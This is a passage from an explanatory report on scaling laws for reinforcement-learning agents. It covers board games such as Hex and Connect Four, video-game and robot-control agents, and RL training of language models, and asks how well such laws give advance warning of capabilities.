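Two of Jones's other figures don't seem to follow from his fitted constants. He reported that with each step in board size, the compute needed to do any better than random play grows fourfold, and the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo. The constants imply that the compute grows by a factor of 2.1 and the gap by 270 Elo. The published figures also conflict with each other. If the compute needed to beat random play grows fourfold and the compute needed for perfect play grows sevenfold, the ratio between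 them grows by a factor of 7/4. At 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, that adds only about 120 Elo to the gap. The sevenfold figure does match the constants. A survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), repeats both the fourfold and sevenfold figures without comment.

### Predicting a hard problem from easy ones

The laws for language models extrapolate from small models to large ones. Jones also extrapolated from easy versions of a problem to hard ones. He fitted the formula to results from the smaller boards alone and used it to predict results on larger boards. The prediction error fell roughly exponentially as he added more board sizes to the fit.

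This could give a much earlier warning, because it helps with the flat part of the curve, where small systems show no sign of an ability. Suppose a researcher has 10¹² FLOP of compute. Agents trained with that much would still play at random on the 9×9 board, and testing them there would not show when they will improve. But they would already play perfectly on the 3×3 board, and on the 5×5 and 7×7 boards they would be improving with more compute. The researcher could use these smaller boards to estimate how much compute agents need to start improving at 9×9 and how much they need to play it perfectly, which is about 16,000 times what the researcher has.

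To use this method elsewhere, a forecaster needs a set of problems that differ in difficulty but are otherwise alike, as Hex boards of different sizes are. The equivalent of a 3×3 board is much less obvious for a task like breaking into a company's network. AISI measures cybersecurity tasks by how long they take humans, which is roughly comparable to board size, but longer tasks can also need skills that short ones don't.

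*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier studies, including those by Jones and by Neumann and Gros, for not validating their predictions. The criticism is fair for compute, because a line's good fit to existing agents doesn't show that it would predict the performance of a much larger one. But it is too broad, because Jones did compare predictions with results for board size.

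### More training or more thinking

An AlphaZero agent can also play better without further training by running more simulations before each move. Jones found that on the 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times more compute could reach the same rating with about 15 times less compute at play time, down to the minimum of a single simulation.

A forecast of an agent's rating from its training compute is valid only for a given amount of search per move. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess network trained in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. During training it reached a rating of roughly 2,400 with 64 simulations per move, and the finished network was rated 3,251 with 100,000. The two ratings come from different tests, so the difference is approximate. Still, someone who had seen only the 64-simulation tests would have badly underestimated the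 finished program. Developers can also see an ability early by giving a weak agent far more time than it would get in normal use.

### No sudden jumps in Hex

Jones did not know beforehand whether strength would rise smoothly or in spikes. A spike at some level of compute might have meant that the agents had discovered an important idea, and a spike at some board size might have meant that the game had become complex enough to contain one. He found neither kind of spike, which supports Christiano's expectation of smooth progress, at least for a simple game and for the best of many agents.

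Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen in a game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins, because a player with twice as many draws has the highest number two-thirds of the time. He wondered whether each Hex agent in effect has a pool of strategies whose size depends on its compute, but considered the evidence too weak to say so.

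The comparison is only approximate. A player with ten times as many random draws as its opponent wins 10 games out of 11, a lead of exactly 400 Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this figure as a yardstick for other agents, because anyone can gain that much from ten times the compute by making more independent attempts and keeping the best. Jones's agents gained about 510 Elo from extra training, somewhat more than they would have gained from extra independent attempts.

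A smooth rise in Elo can produce a fairly abrupt change in results. At Jones's slope, an agent goes from scoring 10% against a fixed opponent to scoring 90% when its compute increases about 31-fold. A human champion who followed only match results would see little change until shortly before losing, which may be part of why AlphaGo's victories surprised so many people.

### Connect Four and Pentago

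Neumann and Gros tested whether two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, follow similar laws. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, players try to line up five marbles on a 6×6 board, and each turn they place a marble and then rotate a quarter of the board. Pentago has up to 288 possible moves per turn, while Connect Four has at most seven.

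The two physicists trained AlphaZero agents with networks of 4 to 256 neurons per layer and repeated each training run six times. They calculated Elo ratings from matches among 1,326 Connect Four agents and among 714 Pentago agents. To keep the results general, they left most training settings at their defaults. In both games, Elo rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters when training was long enough, and with the logarithm of compute when the network was the best size for the amount of compute. The lines flattened only as the agents approached perfect play.

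| Game | Exponent of strength in parameters | Exponent of strength in compute | Exponent of best network size in compute | Elo per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 220 |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 220 |
| Hex (from Jones's data) | – | 1.3 | – | 510 |

The exponent for the best network size follows from the other two. If strength grows as N^0.88 with enough training, and as C^0.55 when the network is the best size for the compute, then the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or roughly C^0.63. The networks that performed best at each compute budget fell on a line with this slope. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about four times larger and use the rest of the compute for more games. For language models, the equivalent advice from Chinchilla was to roughly triple both parameters and data.

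Connect Four and Pentago are quite different games, but their exponents are nearly identical, which suggests that some families of games share a law. Hex is a two-player game of the same general kind, yet its exponent is more than twice as large. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games themselves or from the design of the networks, since Jones varied depth as well as width. A forecaster who assumed that Hex had the same exponent as the other two games would have expected an agent with ten times its opponent's compute to score 78% at Hex, when it would score 95%.

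These studies also show that a scaling law can be found with little compute. Neumann and Gros saw a clear trend in their first trial runs, on a desktop computer with four processor cores. But DeepMind published AlphaZero's results in 2017, before either study, so the laws were found too late to give advance warning of superhuman play in Go or chess.

### When larger networks play worse

In their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros also tested Oware, an African game in which players move seeds around two rows of pits and capture them. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell sharply. They suspected that the input format caused the drop, because their Oware networks received counts of seeds, while the networks for the other games received only zeros and ones.

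Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same pattern in checkers, which they call inverse scaling, and proposed a different explanation for it. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings than those at the peak of the original curve, so the pattern was not caused by agents running out of room to improve.

The proposed explanation starts from how often each board position occurs. If positions are ranked from most to least common, the frequency of the position at rank n is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0 in Connect Four and Pentago. This pattern, called Zipf's law, also describes word frequencies in ordinary text. In a game, it arises because each position can lead to several others. Every game begins from the same position. If the first player has seven moves and chooses at random, each of the next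 seven positions appears in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 after that in a forty-ninth. With each move, the number of possible positions grows about sevenfold and each one becomes seven times rarer, so frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank.

Neumann and Gros connected this to the quantization model, which Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues had proposed in 2023 to explain why language models have power laws. It assumes that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, or quanta, that each skill takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity, and that the network learns the most frequently useful skills first. A larger network has room for more of the rare skills. Each additional skill is needed less often than the last, so it reduces the loss by less. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the loss falls as a power of network size.

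Some of the results fit this account. In Connect Four, the agents estimated common positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the common ones come early in the game and are much harder for a conventional program to solve. The researchers also changed how often different positions occurred by making the agents choose moves more or less randomly during test games. As long as this didn't affect the quality of their moves, the exponent relating strength to network size changed along with the Zipf exponent.

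The numbers don't carry over, though. With α between 0.8 and 1.0, the quantization model's exponent for loss, α − 1, is zero or negative, which would mean no improvement with size. Neumann and Gros use positions only as a stand-in for skills, because nobody knows how to list the skills that AlphaZero learns, and one skill may apply to many positions.

In Oware and checkers, unlike the other two games, players remove pieces until few are left, so most games pass through one of a small number of nearly empty boards. Checkers, for example, has only 992 arrangements of two kings. These late positions are therefore among the most common, along with the openings. In Oware, the most common positions, down to about rank 160, are all openings, and more than 80% of those beyond that rank are late positions.

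The larger Oware networks estimated late positions better than the smaller networks did, but estimated opening positions worse. As the largest network trained, its estimates of late positions kept improving, while its estimates of opening positions improved early and then got worse. Accurate estimates of late positions matter little, because even a search with a poor network can find the right move when few moves remain.

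Neumann and Gros suggest that this happens because the correct value of an opening changes during training, while the value of a nearly finished game hardly changes. The same opening may usually lead to a draw between two beginners and to a win for the first player between two experts. Earlier research had found that changing the values a network is trained to predict can make some of its neurons stop responding, which reduces its capacity. A small network has mostly learned openings, so it has to relearn them when their values change. A large one has also learned thousands of late positions whose values are still correct, so its overall error stays low and it may get stuck with poor estimates of the openings.

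This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only two games with the problem and two without, and the pattern is harder to see in checkers than in Oware. When the researchers removed the late turns from the Oware training data, the larger networks still failed.

Whether inverse scaling misleads a forecaster depends on which curve they use. In the 2022 results for Oware, the best rating at each compute budget rose steadily over several orders of magnitude, because the failed networks were never the best at any budget. It rose by about 150 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, more slowly than in the other games. Extending the curve of rating against network size from small networks would have wrongly predicted that large ones would be strong. The later fall in that curve didn't mean that Oware agents had reached their limit, since other settings produced stronger ones.

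### Chess and Go

Neumann and Gros expect chess and Go to avoid this problem, because games of Go end with many stones on the board and checkmate can happen with many pieces left. But no comparable set of training runs has tested their law on the full-sized games. When they extended their line for the best network size to the compute DeepMind used, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much smaller than the line predicted. If the line applied to Go and chess, DeepMind could have made the networks up to 100 times larger and got stronger play for the same training compute. Neumann and Gros warned that Go and chess are much larger than the games they tested, and that DeepMind's networks had a different design. DeepMind also had a reason to prefer small networks, since they allow more search within a time limit.

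DeepMind's published training curve for AlphaGo Zero looks less smooth than Jones's lines. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes it as large improvements from small increases in training time, followed by plateaus. This pattern is consistent with a smooth law, because the curve follows one network of fixed size, which stops improving when it runs out of capacity. Jones's lines follow the best agent at each compute budget, which means switching to a larger network as the budget grows. Someone who sees only one training run may therefore mistake the limit of that network for the limit of the method.

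Better designs also shift the scaling curve. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports a network that outplays AlphaZero with an eighth of the computation. Much of the 2026 chess project's progress came from changes to the network design and the way it generated games, which a scaling law fitted to one fixed method would not predict.

### What an Elo forecast leaves out

Elo ratings are relative, and Jones's scale runs from random play to perfect play with no humans on it, so his formula can't be used to predict when an agent will beat the best human. That would require games between the agents and rated humans. Once an agent can beat the best human, more Elo may make no practical difference. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines can keep improving but have long been strong enough to beat any human.

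A single rating also assumes that strength is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C even more often. Agents trained by self-play could break this rule, because they may share habits that an unfamiliar opponent can exploit. Neumann and Gros checked for this bias by rating their Connect Four agents only against versions of the perfect-play program weakened by varying amounts. The exponent for network size was almost the same. But those opponents all used one strategy, so the check can't rule out a weakness that a different style of play would expose.

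An Elo forecast predicts skill directly instead of inferring it from loss, but only for one game. A forecast that an agent will play perfect Hex at 10¹⁸ FLOP doesn't predict how well it would play checkers, which the agent could not play without new training.

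## Scaling laws in single-agent reinforcement learning

Agents that play Hex or chess have opponents, so researchers can rate them by who beats whom. Many other reinforcement-learning agents act alone, for example controlling a simulated robot or playing a single-player video game. Researchers usually judge these agents by mean episode return. But the environment's designer decides what earns a reward, and the return may not rise steadily as the agent becomes more skilled.

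In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level, and the run ends early if an enemy destroys the agent. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) explains that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The agent's average score, or return, therefore climbs unevenly during training, and a line fitted to one part of the curve may predict the next part badly.

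### Using compute to measure skill

Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the return with a measure they called intrinsic performance. They trained a family of models in the same way, varying the size and the amount of training. An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the family to the same return. If averaging 15 points in StarPilot takes at least 10¹⁵ FLOP, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, even if its developer chose a bad size and used ten times as much compute.

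They found that intrinsic performance, I, roughly follows the formula

I^(−β) = (a/N)^α + (b/S)^γ

where N is the number of parameters, S is the number of steps the agent takes in its environment, and the other letters are constants. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted a formula of the same shape to language models, with the loss on the left-hand side.

The team tested this on three kinds of task. The first was Procgen, a set of video games with program-generated levels, from which they used the easy and hard versions of StarPilot and two other games, CoinRun and FruitBot. The second was a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, with up to 82.6 billion steps of training. In the third and simplest, the agent saw handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and got a reward for each one it labelled correctly. The formula fitted the learning curves in all of them once the team excluded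 an early stretch of training.

Part of this success is guaranteed, because the best agent at each compute budget has an intrinsic performance equal to its compute by definition. Those agents therefore fall on a straight line in any game. The definition does not guarantee that models too large or too small for their budget will also follow the formula, but they do. This lets a developer work out the best model size for a larger budget.

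### Model size and length of training

According to the formula, the best model size grows as a power of compute, with an exponent of 1/(1 + α/γ). For the hard version of StarPilot, α is 0.453 and γ is 0.533, so the exponent is 0.54. With ten times the compute, the formula implies that the best model is about 3.5 times larger and trained for about 2.9 times as many steps.

The exponent relating optimal model size to training compute was between about 0.40 and 0.65 for Procgen, between 0.66 and 0.80 for MNIST, and about 0.76 for Dota 2, compared with the Chinchilla value of 0.5 for language models. These exponents describe how large the model should be and do not predict how well it will perform.

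Hilton and colleagues thought that careful measurements might give an exponent of 0.5 everywhere, but considered their own results inconclusive. They had taken snapshots at different points of the same training runs, and this can distort the exponent compared with doing a separate, properly tuned run for each compute budget.

This uncertainty affects estimates of the compute needed to train a very large model. A model 1,000 times larger needs about 5,600 times the compute if the exponent is 0.8, but about 32 million times if it is 0.4. Cotra's "biological anchors" method makes a long extrapolation of this kind, starting from a model size based on the human brain.

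The amount of training a model of a given size needs varies even more between tasks. Dota 2 and the simplest version of the MNIST task have similar exponents, but a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use its compute efficiently. An earlier study found about a 20-fold difference between models of small images and models of language.

Delayed rewards may explain part of this gap. If a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, the agent has trouble telling which action that was. An experiment with the MNIST task imitated this difficulty by making the agent credit each reward to actions up to about 256 steps back, although only the latest one mattered. The number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to how far back the credit extended. But each digit was independent of the one before,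 so the agent never had to explore or plan, as it would in most environments. Forecasters can't yet use this result to estimate how much training a realistic long task would need.

### Forecasts that stop at known scores

A law for intrinsic performance can't predict a return that no agent has reached. It might predict that an agent will have an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁷ FLOP, but to find the corresponding return, someone has to train agents with that much compute and measure it. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that without a natural performance metric, meaning one that already follows a simple law, "we cannot extrapolate to unseen performance levels".

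The researchers could still predict how quickly other models would reach a known score. In StarPilot, they estimated that an infinitely wide network would match the final score of their largest model in about half as many steps. Even that network would need about 18 million steps to average 20 points, roughly 10,000 times as many as a human needs.

The team found natural metrics for two of their games. In CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes falls as a power of intrinsic performance. The exponents are about 0.40 and 0.48 for the two difficulty levels, though the main text and the appendix differ on which is which. At these rates, an agent that fails on 10% of levels would fail on about 4% with ten times the compute. But the team fitted this law only to agents that were already fairly good at the game, with less than one failure for every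 two successes, so it can't be used to predict when a failing agent will start to succeed.

Dota 2 has two players, so the team could use TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. The law held well at first, but the strongest agents fell below it. The team suspected that this family of models had a maximum rating and tried two formulas that included a maximum, which put it at 35 and 54. Under the team's simplest formula, which has no maximum, raising the rating by that 19-point difference would take more than 3,000 times the compute. The data were not enough to determine which maximum was right, if either was.

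### Simulated contests between solo agents

Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a way to give Elo ratings to agents that never play each other. They set aside 1,024 versions of a game and had every agent play each one alone. They then compared each pair of agents on each version, counting the higher return as a win and a tie as half a win for each agent. They converted the win rates to Elo and set the rating of random play to 0.

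Suppose one agent scores 5, 7, 30 and 12 on four levels and another scores 6, 8, 9 and 13. The first has the higher average, 13.5 to 9, because of one lucky level, but the second scores higher on the other three. Elo depends only on which score is higher, so winning a level by a large margin counts the same as winning it by a small one. This removes much of the unevenness caused by how designers set the rewards.

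The researchers applied this to StarPilot and to Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat. They used A2C, a 2016 algorithm. It trains a policy and a value estimate, as AlphaZero does, but it does no search. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than the value estimate.

They began by searching for good training settings at small budgets, trying 196 combinations of learning rate, batch size and model size at each. They extended the trends in the best settings to larger budgets. Then they trained models of several sizes at each of five budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, with ten runs per size, and fitted a line to the best Elo at each budget:

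- StarPilot: Elo = 241 · log₁₀ C − 3,186
- Craftax: Elo = 224 · log₁₀ C − 1,987

where C is the training compute in FLOP. They tested these lines at 10 and 100 times the largest budget in the fit.

| Game | Compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Prediction minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −44.5 |
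| StarPilot | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 |

These are good forecasts by the standards of the field. An agent 80 points below its predicted rating would win about 39% of contests, instead of half, against an agent that had met the prediction. The agents trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP were about as strong as the lines predicted for 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, an error of a little over a factor of two in compute.

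But both forecasts at 10¹⁹ FLOP were too high, by almost the same amount. In Craftax, the best result rose by only 98 points between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, when the law implies 224. With a 98-point lead, the larger agent would win 64% of contests against the smaller one, rather than the 78% it would win with a 224-point lead.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the larger run. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the team tried ten network widths and reported the best result, while at 10¹⁹ they trained only the width calculated from their scaling law. The width calculated for 10¹⁸ FLOP scored 2,062.8. Relative to that score, the gain is 123 points, still little more than half of what the law implies. In StarPilot, the same comparison gives a gain of 210 points out of an expected 241.

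The larger runs also used a learning rate and batch size extrapolated from much smaller runs, and nobody searched for better values at that scale. The shortfall in Craftax could therefore come from poor settings, or the curve could be starting to flatten. More runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP with different settings would help distinguish the two. Until then, extending the Craftax line to 10²⁰ or 10²¹ FLOP will probably overestimate performance.

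Mean episode return gave less accurate forecasts. In StarPilot, a straight line fitted the smaller agents' returns but predicted the larger agents' returns less accurately than the Elo line predicted their Elo. In Craftax, the returns did not follow a line even within the range of the fit, and the forecast for 10¹⁸ FLOP was far off.

The team's forecasts of the best model size were 31% too high in StarPilot and 3% too high in Craftax, but models of the forecast sizes performed almost as well as the best ones. The exponent for StarPilot was 0.44, whereas Hilton and colleagues had found exponents of 0.54 and 0.65 for the same game when they varied network width. The two teams used different algorithms and measured model size differently, so a scaling exponent depends on more than the game.

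An Elo forecast also doesn't describe what the agent will be able to do. The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result, though it trained on 135 billion frames and the earlier agent trained on 4 billion. The Elo law predicted that this agent would usually outscore the smaller ones, but it could not be used to predict the 54% score or which parts of the game the agent would master. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that Elo may be less informative where the rewards themselves have an important meaning.

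### Why a smaller model briefly did better

At compute budgets below the range of the Elo fits, Craftax showed a local form of inverse scaling. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, fell behind it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again by 10¹⁵. A developer who had stopped at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP might have concluded that larger models wasted compute.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that a rule of the game caused this. On most levels of Craftax, the agent has to defeat enemies to unlock the door to the next level, eight in all. On the first level, the door to the dungeon is always open, but it is surrounded by stone inside a mountain, so fighting is easier to learn than reaching the door. Agents first learned to fight. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, they learned to enter the dungeon, which earned more reward, and stopped fighting because they no longer needed to.

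An agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need a larger network, because it can reuse the capacity that the old skill took up. A smaller network also trains on more of the game for the same compute. The timing of changes in the two skills' success rates during training supports this explanation. The team did not change the rule and retrain the agents, which would have tested it more directly.

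They compared the pattern to "ray interference", which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind had described in *Ray Interference*. It occurs when learning one part of a task interferes with learning another and the agent learns from its own behaviour, so that it gets little useful experience of anything it does badly. Such interference often happens when both parts use the same network.

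The simplest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses correctly in one of them. The strength of the learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p) if the agent learns from its own rewards, and to 1 − p if a teacher shows it the correct action. At p = 0.01, the teacher's signal is 100 times stronger, because an agent learning from rewards rarely tries the correct action.

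Now suppose both situations share some of the network's parameters, and the agent is right 30% of the time in one and 10% in the other. In the equations of Schaul and colleagues, the weaker skill gets worse whenever p(1 − p) is more than twice as large for the stronger skill as for the weaker one. Here the values are 0.21 and 0.09, so the agent gets better at the stronger skill and worse at the weaker one. Once it has mastered the stronger skill, it has to learn the other from a very low level, and its overall performance stays almost flat for a long time.

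The number of plateaus increased with the number of skills. In experiments with eight situations, successive plateaus typically grew exponentially longer. The plateaus disappeared when each situation had its own network, when the agent learned from random behaviour instead of its own, or when a teacher supplied the answers.

Language models trained to predict text are less prone to such plateaus because the text supplies the right answer at every step, however bad the model is. This is one reason to expect their curves to be smoother than those of agents that learn from reward.

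Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling in reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the rewards fit the rules of the environment, and they argue against expecting a scaling law for every environment. One anomaly in one game is limited evidence, especially since the overall trend in Craftax was regular enough to give useful forecasts. But the conclusion is modest. A designer can reward almost anything, so some environments will surely have irregular curves. It would be more useful to know how common such environments are, but two games are too few to show that.

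### Agents that learn the value of actions

Value-based reinforcement learning, another family of methods, had a reputation for scaling badly. The agent trains a network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, and favours actions with high estimates. Training moves each estimate towards the reward that followed plus the network's estimate for the next step, so the network learns partly from its own estimates. According to *Stop Regressing* (2024), simply enlarging the network could make these agents perform worse.

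Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, challenged this reputation with experiments on 12 simulated robot-control tasks. Value-based agents can store their experience and train on it repeatedly. More training updates for each new step of experience mean that the agent needs less experience but more compute. The team found that the number of steps needed to reach a given return follows

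D = D_min · (1 + (u/u₀)^(−α))

where u is the number of updates per step, D_min is the least experience that could be enough, and u₀ and α are fitted constants. For one simulated humanoid, D_min is 180,000 steps, u₀ is 4.02 and α is 0.69. Going from 1 update per step to 16 reduces the experience needed from about 650,000 steps to 250,000. By the team's formula for compute, this takes about 2.5 times as much computation.

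This could help a robotics developer decide whether to buy more computers or more robots, but it is of limited use as advance warning. In one test, the team fitted the training settings on 1 to 8 updates per step and tried them at 0.5 and 16, a factor of two beyond the data at each end. They also held out their two largest budgets and reported that the trend from smaller budgets predicted a good number of updates per step for them. In both tests they predicted how best to use a budget. They avoided extrapolating the return itself, which they described as possibly "arbitrary and non-smooth".

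Largely the same team then added model size in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025). Their formula for the experience needed has a minimum plus one term that grows with fewer updates and another that grows with a smaller network, much like the three terms of the Chinchilla formula. On average over four tasks, its error was 10.0% for the combinations used in the fit, 14.9% for combinations between them and 18.0% for combinations outside their range. The constants depend on the target return, so the formula can give the experience needed to reach a particular return only after some runs have reached it. The researchers assumed that a larger total budget would bring a higher return, but left the relation between the two unknown.

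Fu and colleagues also found a reason value-based agents could seem not to scale. Small networks got worse at predicting the value of unfamiliar actions when each update used a large batch of experience, while large networks benefited from large batches. They suggest that a small network can't correct one estimate without disturbing others, and that a larger batch worsens this by making the network fit its own poor estimates more closely.

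To test this, they trained an additional network only to copy the guesses. Even a large network trained to copy them had high errors on new data when the guesses came from a small network, but smaller networks did quite well when the guesses came from a large one.

The best batch size therefore depends strongly on model size. At 8 updates per step, it varied about 40-fold between the smallest and largest networks, although agents often did nearly as well with somewhat different batch sizes. Lourie and colleagues had similarly found that the scaling law for small language models became visible only after a thorough search for good settings. An outsider who had seen only the earlier attempts to enlarge value-based agents might have concluded that the method had no future, but its developers just hadn't yet found the settings that made larger networks useful.

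## Scaling laws for reinforcement learning on language models

The agents in the previous section started with no knowledge, but developers also apply reinforcement learning (RL) to language models already pretrained on text. Since 2024 they have done this on a much larger scale to improve the models' reasoning, and much of the models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from this second stage. The pretraining scaling laws don't cover this stage, because they predict a model's loss on text, whereas RL trains the model to earn rewards. RL on language models is therefore a current test of how soon researchers find a scaling law after the training method changes.

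OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), the first large systematic study of how reinforcement learning (RL) on language models scales, appeared 13 months later. By then, OpenAI had increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. Developers may have had private scaling laws earlier, but outsiders saw the capability before such laws were published.

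In the version of RL that Khatri and colleagues studied, the model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem and a program checks each one. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Training makes an answer more likely if it scored above its group's average and less likely if it scored below. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is −0.5, so the correct answers are 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

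### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri's team, most of whom did the work at Meta, measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training. They fitted a log-sigmoid law, which is an S-shaped curve when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R(C) is the pass rate after that much training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

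In the largest experiment, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). They fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and refitting it to the whole run gave 65.5%. Fitted ceilings from three repetitions of a smaller run varied by up to 1.5 percentage points, and the team treats 2 points as a reasonable margin of error, so the forecast was accurate to within that margin.

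The forecast was also fairly easy. With a fitted midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a B of 1.70, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run could therefore add at most about 3 points to the pass rate, whatever the starting score, so a prediction of no further improvement would have been nearly right.

The extrapolation range was 2, and about 2.8 for a second run on a larger model called Scout. Both are far below the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's programming forecast for GPT-4, so the warning is short. If the 8-billion-parameter run used 80 chips, as the team's standard runs did, its second half took about 26 days.

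The choice of formula affected the estimated ceiling more than the short range might suggest. A power law fitted to the same half of the run gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when the researchers left out the data below 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% in both cases.

### Training methods with different ceilings

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, and found that the methods differed in their performance ceilings as well as their speed. One cause was a small mismatch between the probabilities that the answer-generating software and the training software compute for the same token. Doing the last step of the calculation at higher precision in both raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. An outsider who had fitted a perfect curve to the earlier method would therefore have put the ceiling 9 points too low.

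The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Reversing these choices one at a time, including the precision fix, hardly changed the ceiling. The effect of any one change therefore depends on what else is in the recipe.

Some changes raise the performance a run eventually reaches but slow its early progress. The table's last column, calculated from the team's fitted constants, shows what share of its eventual gain each run had made by 4,000 GPU-hours.

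| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B | Share of gain by 4,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 | 70% |
| Longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 | 12% |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 | 15% |
| Larger model (Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 | 48% |

A developer who compared the first two runs at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the standard one, and would end up with the weaker model.

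The curve also applies only while training stays stable, because its formula doesn't allow for a fall in performance. The team's version of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Training generally became unstable when 10–15% of answers hit the length limit, and performance then fell and did not recover without intervention.

### Why early results cannot locate the ceiling

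The second run in the table was still far from its midpoint at 4,000 GPU-hours. To see what a forecaster could learn from such a run, multiply the top and bottom of the fraction in the log-sigmoid law by (C/C_mid)^B:

R(C) = R₀ + k·C^B / (1 + (C/C_mid)^B), where k = (A − R₀) / C_mid^B

When C is much smaller than C_mid, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, which leaves

R(C) ≈ R₀ + k·C^B

Early results can therefore determine R₀, k and B, but not A and C_mid separately, because those two appear only inside k and many pairs of values give the same k. A curve with a low ceiling and an early midpoint starts out almost the same as one with a high ceiling and a late midpoint.

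Two invented runs show how large the difference can become. Both start at 20% and have B = 2. The first has a ceiling of 35% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the second has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint of 20,000. Both runs have k = 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling of 35% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 4,000 | 22.1% | 22.3% |
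| 10,000 | 27.5% | 32.0% |
| 20,000 | 32.0% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 34.9% | 77.7% |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, the two models' pass rates differ by 0.24 points. This is less than the error of about 0.3 points that chance alone could produce in a single measurement with 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. Yet one model will end up solving about a third of the problems and the other more than three-quarters.

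The successful forecast for the 8-billion-parameter model avoided this difficulty because it used data up to 4.6 times the midpoint, where the curve had already bent. The researchers also considered only ceilings between 45% and 80%. That didn't matter for their largest run, since the answer lay well inside the range, but with only early data the restriction could largely determine the estimated ceiling. Forecasters therefore can't tell how far a new kind of RL will go until much of the gain has happened.

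### Two laws that fit the same scores

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran into the same problem with real data. At Berkeley, they trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. After 200 training steps they fitted two laws to the scores on five benchmarks. One was the log-sigmoid. The other was a log-linear law:

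R(C) = R₀ + b · ln(C/C_ref)

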